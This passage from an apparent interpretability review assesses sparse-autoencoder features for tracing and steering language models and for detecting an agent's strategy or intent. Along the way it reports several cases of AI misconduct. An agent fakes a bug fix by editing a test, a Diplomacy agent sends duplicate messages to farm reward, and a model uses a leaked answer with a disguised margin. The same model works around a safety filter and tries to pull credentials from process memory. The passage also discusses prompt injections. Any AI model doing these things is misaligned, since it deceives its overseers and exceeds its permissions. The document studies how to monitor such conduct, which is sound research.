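| The assistant's name and creator | 20.2% | +1.8 | +1.9 | +1.9 |
| Feeling hopeless | 6.2% | +1.0 | +0.9 | +1.0 |
| A multiplication | 6.2% | +0.8 | +0.7 | +0.8 |
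| A presidential election | 8.5% | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Fish near coral reefs | 13.8% | +0.3 | +0.4 | +0.4 |

The target's share rose for all eight queries with all three SAEs. If rises and falls were equally likely, all eight would rise by chance about once in 256 times, so the method probably detects something real. But the shifts are small. A question about multiplication raised the mathematics paragraph's share by less than one percentage point, while the paragraph on the assistant's identity had about a fifth of the attribution even for the neutral query. It would help to know how often the target paragraph rose more than the other 11, because someone would need that to identify the relevant instruction.

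The three SAEs never differed by more than 0.2 points on any query. This is expected because the measure adds up all of a paragraph's features, so it hardly matters how the dictionary divides the paragraph's influence among them. The study therefore supports tracing influence by paragraph but gives no reason to prefer turn-averaged features. It also didn't test whether the attribution matches the effect of the instructions on the reply, which could be done by deleting one paragraph at a time and comparing the replies.

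### Tracing a conversation that breaks down

The second case study is a 14-turn conversation in which a chatbot first refuses harmful requests, then complies, and finally produces repetitive nonsense. The full graph had 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million edges. An automatic procedure removed the less influential ones, leaving about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 edges. Der and colleagues then built a smaller graph by hand, starting from the nonsense and following strong edges back through earlier turns. They also grouped features with similar meanings.

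In the resulting graph, a feature for repetitive text depends on a feature for jailbreak prompts, which in turn depends on features for weapons and for AI safety disclaimers in earlier turns. The per-token SAE had no specific feature for jailbreak prompts. Tracing back from repetition with that SAE led to features such as "chemical compound names" and "JSON". The team sees no coherent causal relationship between these features and the nonsense.

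The turn-level graph is much easier to understand, but not necessarily more accurate. A person looking for a sensible story among 110,000 edges has a good chance of finding one, especially when the features have broad descriptions. The per-token path could be more accurate, since models sometimes respond to properties of a text that seem irrelevant to people. Once a text has started repeating itself, a model may also continue the repetition by copying, whatever the earlier turns were about.

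Because other chatbots wrote the replies, the graph can at best explain how Qwen processes this conversation, not why the original chatbot broke down. A direct test would remove the jailbreak feature in the earlier turns and check whether Qwen became less likely to continue the repetition.

### Checking the edges

Der and colleagues tested individual edges by intervention. They took 300 conversations of two, four or six turns and selected the 40 highest-weight edges in each graph. For each edge, they added a unit vector in the source feature's direction at every token of the source turn, then measured the change in the target feature's value before the sparsity rule. They did this for three kinds of SAE, for a total of 36,000 interventions.

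The direction of the change matched the sign of the edge weight in at least 95% of cases in every graph. Per-token features had the strongest rank correlation between edge weights and measured changes, and nested features had the strongest linear correlation. Turn-averaged features had weaker correlations of both kinds. The correlations fell as conversations got longer, which Der and colleagues attribute to effects that a first-order estimate misses.

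A first-order estimate assumes that the effect of a change is proportional to its size. This assumption can fail when either of two causes is sufficient on its own. Suppose two earlier messages mention a topic with strengths $a_1$ and $a_2$, both equal to 1.5, and a later feature has strength $\min(a_1 + a_2, 1)$. The later feature is already at its maximum, so small changes to either message have no effect and both edges have zero weight. Yet removing both messages would lower the feature from 1 to 0. Long conversations often repeat their subject, so such redundancy could well be common.

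Part of the mismatch may instead come from the test itself. If the model responded linearly, the change in $B$ would be the sum of $\hat{d}_A \cdot g_t$ over the source turn. For a turn-averaged feature with strength $\alpha_A$, the edge weight is this sum multiplied by $\alpha_A/|T_A|$, which is 0.2 for a feature with strength 4 in a 20-token turn and 0.01 for one with strength 2 in a 200-token turn. Two edges with the same measured effect could therefore have weights that differ by a factor of 20, even if the first-order estimate were perfect. Longer conversations contain turns of more varied lengths, which could also help explain the falling correlations.

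A more basic limitation is that the test would probably also show good agreement for directions that don't correspond to any concept, because the derivative predicts the effect of a small enough change in any direction, including a random one. Good agreement therefore shows that the edges estimate effects well, but not that the features are the units the model computes with.

Two other scores measure how much of the computation the features cover. Completeness is the share of the input to each node that comes from features or input tokens rather than from error nodes, with more weight for nodes that influence the output more. Replacement is the share of paths from input to output that avoid error nodes. Replacement is stricter. If 70% of the influence at each of three steps came from features, only 0.7³, or 34%, of the paths would consist entirely of features.

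The nested SAE ranked first on both scores despite its slightly higher error on single tokens, followed by the per-token SAE and then the turn-averaged SAE. This order held at every conversation length. The turn-averaged SAE unsurprisingly came last, because everything that averaging removes ends up in its error nodes. Its features therefore accounted for the least of the model's computation, even though they best described a turn in the coverage tests. Current evidence better supports using the nested design for causal analysis.

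### Steering with steady features

Steering changes the text a model writes, so it can capture effects that attribution on a fixed text misses. Bhalla and colleagues steered Gemma-2-2B with 30 features from their Temporal SAE and with roughly corresponding features from two Matryoshka SAEs, one of which was the best available for the model on Neuronpedia, a public collection of SAEs. They encoded each activation, raised the strength of feature $j$ from $f_j$ to $f'_j$, decoded the result and added back the original reconstruction error. Everything else cancels, so the new activation is

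$$x' = \hat{x}' + (x - \hat{x}) = x + (f'_j - f_j)\,d_j,$$

where $d_j$ is the feature's direction.

The team tried nine steering strengths between 10 and 15,000. Llama-3.3-70B graded each output from 0 to 3 for whether it contained the feature's concept, and separately from 0 to 3 for whether it was coherent. Stronger steering usually makes the concept more obvious but the text less coherent, so it is useful to compare how much coherence is lost with each method at the same level of success. The Temporal SAE had a better trade-off than both baselines.

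In one published example, the model continued a text beginning with "We find". Steering with a Temporal feature for medical case reports produced readable medical text at all three strengths shown. Steering with a Matryoshka feature for medical research produced text about physics at the lowest strength, medical text at the middle one and a long string of digits at the highest. Bhalla and colleagues found this pattern more generally, and the baselines needed careful tuning to find a strength that worked.

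Their explanation is that steering usually raises a feature at every position, which is normal for a steady feature but not for one that marks particular words. Suppose a plant-biology feature is active on 95 of the 100 tokens in a biology text, and a feature for the word "the" is active on five. Steering turns each feature on at all 100 tokens, which changes the natural pattern at five positions for plant biology and at 95 for "the". The model then receives a signal to write "the" at every position, so it predictably repeats the word.

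*A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) also found that constant steering with SAE features often leads to a single repeated word. It addresses this by weakening the added vector from token to token. Steering with the Matryoshka features in the same way would show how much of the Temporal SAE's advantage comes from a steering method that happens to suit it.

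The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect, partly because some of the Temporal features seem to come from outside the high-level group. That group is the first 20% of the dictionary, so if features are numbered in dictionary order, its numbers should end near 3,300. At least seven of the steered features have higher numbers, including those for vaccines (10,213) and smells (8,147), and so would not have been trained to stay steady. Comparing high-level features with the others in the same SAE would be a cleaner test of whether steadiness helps.

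The features also don't match exactly across the SAEs. For example, the Temporal feature for vaccines is matched with a Neuronpedia feature for viruses and their genetic material. The judge graded each output against the description of the feature used to produce it, and Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge that Neuronpedia's more specific descriptions may have lowered its success scores. The comparison with their own Matryoshka SAE is fairer because most of its descriptions are close to the Temporal ones.

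### Steering with passage features

Wang and colleagues ran a larger comparison, with 1,000 features from each of their SAEs on Qwen3.5-9B-Base. They scaled each feature's direction to length 1, multiplied it by a strength $\gamma$ and added it at every position in the prompt and in up to 32 new tokens. Adding the same vector at every token shifts the passage's average by exactly that vector, so this is a natural way to steer with features learned from averages.

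A judge compared each steered text with the unsteered one. It scored movement towards the feature's described concept, $C$, and preservation of coherence, $H$, each from 0 to 100. The combined score is

$$s = C\left(0.7 + 0.3\,\frac{H}{100}\right).$$

An unchanged text has $C = 50$ and $H = 100$, so it scores 50. The team tried strengths of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10, and then strengths up to 50 if none of these changed the text. They kept the best score for each feature and averaged these scores over the 1,000 features. The Mean-Chunk SAE had the highest average, above the Temporal and BatchTopK SAEs.

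The score penalizes incoherence only lightly. A completely unusable text that is unmistakably about the concept gets 70, while a fully coherent text that shifts modestly towards the concept might get 65. A feature that makes the model repeat one relevant word could therefore score well, although Bhalla and colleagues wanted to avoid this failure.

Keeping the best of several attempts also raises the scores. If a feature has no effect and the judge gives 40, 50 or 60 at random, the average score is 50, but the best of five averages about 59. This raises every SAE's score, so the ranking may still be right, but a score above 50 doesn't by itself show that steering worked.

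The descriptions may also favour the passage SAEs. A language model wrote them from whole passages of 128 tokens, with instructions to look for a shared topic, style or purpose and to ignore individual trigger words. If a per-token feature responds to "however", its description might mention academic arguments. Steering with that feature could then make "however" more frequent, as expected, and still get a low score. Mean-Chunk's lead is evidence that its directions better match descriptions of passages, but per-token features can have strong effects that don't raise their scores on this test.

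Random directions, or features paired with the wrong descriptions, would be a useful baseline, as *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows. The study steered a model using groups of features that seemed to form meaningful geometric shapes. All eight groups that qualified for the test had positive scores, but control groups without the proposed structure scored about as well as most of them. Only one group had both a positive steering score and a significant advantage in a separate prediction test.

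Even against such a baseline, successful steering would show only that adding a direction can produce a behaviour. Adding a direction for medical writing may make the model start a case report even if something else normally causes it to start one. To test whether the model relies on a feature, researchers would have to remove it from texts where it is already active and see whether the behaviour weakens. Neither steering study includes this experiment.

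## Whether the features capture strategy or intent

The coding agent in the earlier example edits a failing test so that it passes, then reports that the bug is fixed. A reviewer would want to know whether the agent meant to fake the fix or misunderstood the test. The commands could be the same either way, so a feature that reliably detects test editing doesn't show which happened.

### What a strategy feature would have to do

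A feature would count as capturing a strategy or an aim if it met four requirements:

- It follows the plan through changes of wording and topic. A feature for faking a fix should be active whether the agent edits the test, deletes it or hard-codes the expected answer.
- It separates runs with similar text but different aims, such as editing a test to hide a bug and editing it because the test itself is wrong.
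- It is active before the act that gives the plan away. If it appears only at the false report, it may just be a feature for false reports.
- Changing it changes what the agent does. Weakening it should make the agent less likely to fake the fix, without simply making it worse at coding.

The requirement of similar text can't be extended to identical text when both runs use the same model, because a model's activations depend only on its weights and the text so far. Two such runs have the same activations. If one then turns to cheating and the other doesn't, the difference comes from the random choice of tokens, and no feature could have told the runs apart beforehand. A real difference in aims has to come from something like an instruction that only one agent received or training that changed one agent's weights.

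Two of the main studies run an agent's text through a different language model. That model doesn't have the agent's weights, so its features can only detect aims that leave some trace in the text.

### Subject, style and persona

There is good evidence for features that represent a text's subject, including the slow states of Persistent SAEs and the classification results for passage codes. There is also evidence for features that represent style and persona. Der and colleagues had Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct answer 20 questions under pairs of system prompts, one encouraging and the other discouraging evil, hallucination or sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). For 240 other traits, such as being poetic or paranoid, they used existing replies. They divided each feature's average strength in replies with the trait by its average in replies without it. The table gives the top feature for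 four traits.

| Trait | Turn-averaged SAE | Ratio | Per-token SAE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | Dismissive and insulting speech | 326 | Jailbroken personas giving harmful instructions | 203 |
| Poetic | Creative poems and rhymes | 610 | Verse and rhyming compositions | 462 |
| Sycophancy | Friendly farewells and pleasantries | 76 | Jailbroken AI producing harmful content | 86 |
| Hallucination | Declining to predict uncertain events | 45 | Prepositions and conjunctions in invented narratives | 42 |

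Both SAEs have features that clearly fit evil and poetic replies. The training data was text by other chatbots, but Qwen wrote the evil replies itself, so these features are not limited to other chatbots' text. The ratios exaggerate the differences somewhat, because a feature that is almost absent from the opposite replies gets a huge ratio even if it is weak in the replies it fits.

The results for hallucination are much less convincing. The top turn-averaged feature is close to the opposite of the trait, and the sixth concerns chemical equations. This is understandable, because whether a claim is a hallucination depends on what the model knows, and an invented date looks just like a real one.

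Sycophancy falls in between. The leading turn-averaged features cover pleasantries, praise and pep talks, while a feature for agreeing with the user's statements ranks ninth. But a curt "Yes, that's right" in answer to a false claim is sycophantic without being warm. The system prompts changed the model's manner and its aim together, so this test can't separate the two. A test that included flat replies agreeing with false claims and warm replies correcting them could.

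The coverage tests don't show whether the features capture strategy or intent either, because their "intent" field records only the visible purpose of a single turn. An honest sales pitch and a fraudulent one could both be labeled "to persuade the reader to buy".

### What averaging can hide

A plan usually has an order. Asking for permission and then deleting files is fine, but deleting the files and then asking is not. Averaging activations discards this order, just as pooling codes does, because for any rearrangement $\pi$ of the positions,

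$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} x_{\pi(t)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} x_t .$$

A turn-averaged SAE can still tell the two cases apart if the activations themselves reflect what came before.

Suppose an activation has three numbers, for asking, deleting and acting without permission. The table treats each step as one activation.

| Run | First step | Second step | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask, then delete | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
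| Delete, then ask, if the model ignores context | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| Delete, then ask, if the model notices the missing permission | (0, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |

The average differs only if the language model has already inferred that permission is missing and represents this at some position. An SAE trained on averages can capture that representation, but it can't determine the order itself.

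Averaging over a whole trajectory may dilute the signal of strategy or intent too much to detect. Encoding each turn separately reduces the dilution and preserves the order of the turns. A single code for the whole trajectory can't show whether a feature became active before or after the act that revealed the strategy or intent.

Averaging also mixes up the places where a concept appears. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) takes the opposite approach with MIND, a method for monitoring the networks that control robots. At each step $t$, MIND applies one dictionary to every position it reads and puts the codes side by side,

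$$f_t = \big[\,f(h_t^{(p)})\,\big]_{p \in \mathcal{P}},$$

where $h_t^{(p)}$ is the activation at position $p$. Some positions hold parts of the camera image, others hold the words of the instruction, and others hold the coming action. When the gripper is about to close on a black bowl, the features that turn on at the action positions follow that movement. A feature's position is thus part of its meaning.

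The same distinction matters for a software agent. A feature for deleting files means one thing in the user's request, another in a web page the agent reads, and another in a command the agent is writing. Averaging over all three would mix a warning against deletion with the deletion itself.

### Strategies in a negotiation game

The most direct search for strategies used per-token features. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large open model, as it was trained to play Full-Press Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory, negotiate by message and sometimes betray one another. The model's performance improved in one training run but not in another. Each run had 25 batches of 128 games, so the two runs produced 6,400 trajectories. Most of the analysis used 900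 trajectories from the successful run.

The team ran the games through a different model, Gemma 3 27B, and applied a public SAE with about 262,000 features to its activations. They kept only the feature strengths on the agent's own output, pooled them over each game, and looked for features that rose or fell as training went on.

A game runs to about 50,000 tokens, but Gemma processed the games in windows of 1,024. If the agent promises peace and attacks 2,000 tokens later, no activation reflects both events directly. A feature could respond to the betrayal only if the text near the attack mentioned the promise.

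Yan and colleagues found that single features were often uninformative even when their descriptions were right. They therefore developed Meta-Autointerp, which builds hypotheses from groups of features:

1. A language model describes each feature and rates from 1 to 5 how much it helps in understanding the agent.
2. Features with a rating below 3 drop out.
3. A language model groups the remaining features by their descriptions, keeping those that rise during training apart from those that fall.
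4. For each group, it writes a hypothesis about how the agent's behaviour changed.

One such group, or Meta-Feature, combines four features into a "Napoleon" persona. Two of them, for empire and for royal titles, rose sharply at batch 13. The instructions for the grouping step give another example, which groups words such as "our" and "my", verbs such as "coordinate" and phrases such as "I propose" as "alliance-building language". The idea of an alliance comes from the language model that reads the descriptions, not from any single SAE feature, and the model could group features that never occur in the same game.

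To test the hypotheses, the team showed three language models a 250-token sample from the first five batches and one from the last five, and asked which came later. The models answered once with a hypothesis and once without. Separately, three developers of the game environment rated whether hypotheses from each source were helpful and whether they were interpretable.

| Source of hypotheses | Significantly helped the judges | Rated helpful | Rated interpretable |
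|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of SAE features | 26 of 29 (90%) | 85% | 83% |
| Single SAE features | 9 of 20 (45%) | 63% | 72% |
| Language-model summaries of the games | 3 of 14 (21%) | 90% | 86% |

Grouping clearly made the SAE features more useful to the judges, but the test makes it easy to confirm a visible habit. When the hypothesis was that a behaviour increased, the later sample came from a place where the relevant features were strongly active, while the earlier one came from a random place. A judge told that the agent increasingly uses royal titles only had to find the sample with royal titles. This sampling may matter less than it seems, since the average gain for SAE features was 8.0 points with this method and 7.0 with two random samples.

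The best-performing hypotheses are also mostly about manner. The largest gains came from hypotheses about the agent correcting itself mid-thought (53 points) and adopting an imperial persona (47 points). Asking questions to gather intelligence (44 points) and dividing the map into spheres of influence (42 points) are closer to strategy, though both are visible in a short message.

The hypothesis closest to hidden intent was that the agent proposes pacts while secretly planning to attack the same players. It came from the language-model summaries, not the SAE, and its 27-point gain was not significant. That result is at most weak evidence against the hypothesis, because a 250-token sample will rarely contain both the offer and the plan. The successful SAE hypotheses were therefore easier to test than a hypothesis about deception would be.

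People did worse than the language models. In a second study, 32 volunteers gave 277 answers to the same kind of question, using 18 hypotheses. Without a hypothesis, they were right about 48% of the time. Seven of the 12 SAE hypotheses raised their accuracy and five lowered it, while only one of the six hypotheses from summaries raised it. The hypothesis about spheres of influence raised accuracy to 100%, but the one about foreign languages lowered it to 20%. A similar hypothesis had raised the language models' accuracy by 34 points. Yan and colleagues explain the drop by noting that several of the sampled pairs contained no foreign language. They conclude that features that seem interesting and helpful can be worse than useless to people.

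These figures are rough. If half of the answers came with a hypothesis, each hypothesis had only about eight answers, and one answer could change its accuracy by more than 12 points. The overall warning still matters because experts had rated most of the grouped hypotheses as helpful.

The team also put ten of the behaviours, with three examples of each, into the system prompt of an untrained Qwen3 model playing France. Its average score rose from 38.20 to 43.65, or by 14.2%, over ten games with the addition and ten without. The published test gives $t = 2.91$ and $p = 0.006$. If the published spreads of 2.24 and 8.06 are standard deviations, those values fit 20 games per condition. Ten per condition would give

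$$t = \frac{43.65 - 38.20}{\sqrt{(2.24^2 + 8.06^2)/10}} \approx 2.06,$$

with $p$ slightly above 0.05. The improvement is plausible but less certain than it looks.

The result is also hard to credit to the SAE. Yan and colleagues attribute all ten behaviours to the grouped features, but two of them, a focus on attacking Germany and calculated risk-taking, match hypotheses from the language-model summaries. The experiment also had no comparison prompt of similar length containing ordinary advice about Diplomacy. Finally, it changed the agent's prompt rather than a feature inside the agent, so it doesn't meet the requirement that changing the feature should change the behaviour.

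A change in behaviour can easily look like a change in strategy. A classifier using 20 SAE features began to distinguish the successful run from the failed one at batch 6, three batches before their rewards separated. This result came from a single feature, which marked correct use of the tool that ends a phase of the game. The feature gave a useful early warning, but counting calls to the tool might have done the same.

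The SAE also revealed that the agent was sending duplicate messages. Each message during a movement phase earned a reward of 0.02, so this looks like a deliberate attempt to collect points. But the agent also began to write duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. Yan and colleagues describe this as reward hacking that spread to a similar action. A general habit of repetition would fit the diary entries better than a plan to earn points, and the features for duplicate text are consistent with either.

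### Failed prompt injections

Persistent SAEs, whose features have a decaying memory, are one way to keep an early event visible until an agent acts. Luo and colleagues tested this on prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or tool result that an agent will read. They used trajectories that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct produced on banking, travel and office tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools.

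The team kept only failed injections, where the agent read the attacker's instructions but didn't complete the action the attacker wanted. This was sensible for a monitor because, in a successful attack, a classifier could detect the money transfer or data leak instead of the injection. For comparison, they used trajectories with no injection.

The team then ran each trajectory through Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model. They trained a linear probe on its features at the last token of the injected text and applied the same probe up to 350 tokens later. Fast features and ordinary SAEs gave the best results at the injection, but their results fell towards chance at later tokens, where the slow features kept a clearer signal.

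Few if any features have a memory long enough on its own to explain the late signal, so most of that signal probably comes from features becoming active again.

To test whether the signal affects a decision, Luo and colleagues cut each trajectory at various distances after the injection and asked Gemma whether it should flag the trajectory. They combined the 128 features with the largest probe weights into one direction $v$, and added or subtracted it at the last token of the question. They measured

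$$\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[s(x + \alpha v) - s(x - \alpha v)\big],$$

where $x$ is the activation, $\alpha$ sets the size of the change to 10% of the activation's length, and $s$ is Gemma's score for "yes" minus its score for "no". The slow features had the largest and most consistently positive effect, while directions from ordinary SAEs had small or negative effects.

A positive effect doesn't necessarily change the answer. If $s$ is −2 after adding the direction and −4 after subtracting it, $\Delta$ is 1, but Gemma answers "no" both times. The intervention also acts only on the monitor, and Luo and colleagues say they haven't shown any effect on the original agent.

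Detecting an injection shows what the agent read, not what it intends to do. The agent didn't complete the attacker's action in any of these runs, so they don't test whether the probe can detect a decision to obey. The probe may also rely on wording, because the injections came from only two types of attack and are probably similar.

The same benchmark could support a test of intent. Researchers could take runs with the same injected text and compare the features before the first harmful action between runs where the agent later obeys and runs where it doesn't. Reading the agent's own activations would be better than using Gemma, and changing the features in the agent would show whether they influence its choice. Researchers could then use new attacks with different wording and goals to test whether the features track the decision to obey or only the familiar text.

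### Reading the agent's own activations

Anthropic applied SAE features to an agent's own activations in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026). The team used an ordinary per-token SAE, trained on activations from about two thirds of the way through the model. They chose features for concepts such as deception, reward hacking and unsafe behaviour, then took each feature's maximum activation over each transcript from the model's training. They flagged a transcript if the maximum was in the top 1% relative to a reference set.

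With 50 unrelated features, that rule alone would flag about 39% of ordinary transcripts for exceeding at least one threshold. A Claude-based program therefore grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups in which the model was only reading about a concept or writing fiction. People reviewed the most worrying groups. The later system card for Claude Opus 4.7 also includes similar analyses.

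In one flagged episode, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for information about how its task would be graded, before it found the grading criteria. The feature did not precede the search, though, and the search already showed the model's aim.

Another case comes closer to separating accident from intent. The model had instructions not to read database records that contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote an overly broad query that returned the answer. No worrying features were active when it wrote the query, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that the exposure was accidental. Features for cheating became active once the answer was visible. The model then submitted the leaked number with an artificially wide margin of error, while features for strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active.

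The features change at the right moments here, but so does the text. The model wrote out its reasoning about how to avoid an implausibly narrow margin, so a careful reader could have found the deception without an SAE. The absence of worrying features at the query is also weak evidence of innocence unless we know how often they are absent when the model intends to cheat.

Features can also be active when the text doesn't mention what they describe. After a safety filter blocked a dangerous setting in a script, the model planned to leave a place where the user could add the setting later. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active as it wrote this plan, although the text mentioned none of them. This is some evidence that the features meet the requirement about wording. However, a separate tool that turns activations into short descriptions suggested that the model saw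 its workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features tracked the act of getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong, which leaves the model's motive open.

Steering gave a similarly mixed result. In one session, the model lacked the credentials to sign a code change and eventually tried to extract them from the memory of a running process. If an "unsafe and risky code" feature represented the aim of taking this risk, strengthening it should have made the model more likely to search for credentials. Instead, moderate strengthening made the model refuse more often, so it searched less. Weakening the feature also reduced the searching, because the model used ordinary methods. In some other settings, moderate strengthening increased the bad behaviour, and stronger steering made the model refuse.

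Anthropic suggests that such features represent both a forbidden action and disapproval of it. Weak activation can introduce the idea of the action, while strong activation can trigger a refusal. The feature affects behaviour, but its strength can't measure how much the model intends to misbehave.

Persona vectors and similar vectors for emotions, not SAE features, gave the clearest signals before an act. Anthropic cut transcripts just before destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, and had the model continue them. Adding vectors for calm or relaxation made the model think less and act destructively more often, while vectors for frustration or caution had the opposite effect. Without steering, turns before a destructive action also showed more positive emotion and less rigour than turns before the model paused to think in otherwise similar transcripts.

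This evidence includes timing, matched transcripts and an effect on behaviour, although it comes from an early version of the model. But the vectors seem to capture how readily the model stops to think. An agent in a hurry can damage a production database while trying to answer a simple question about it, without planning any harm.
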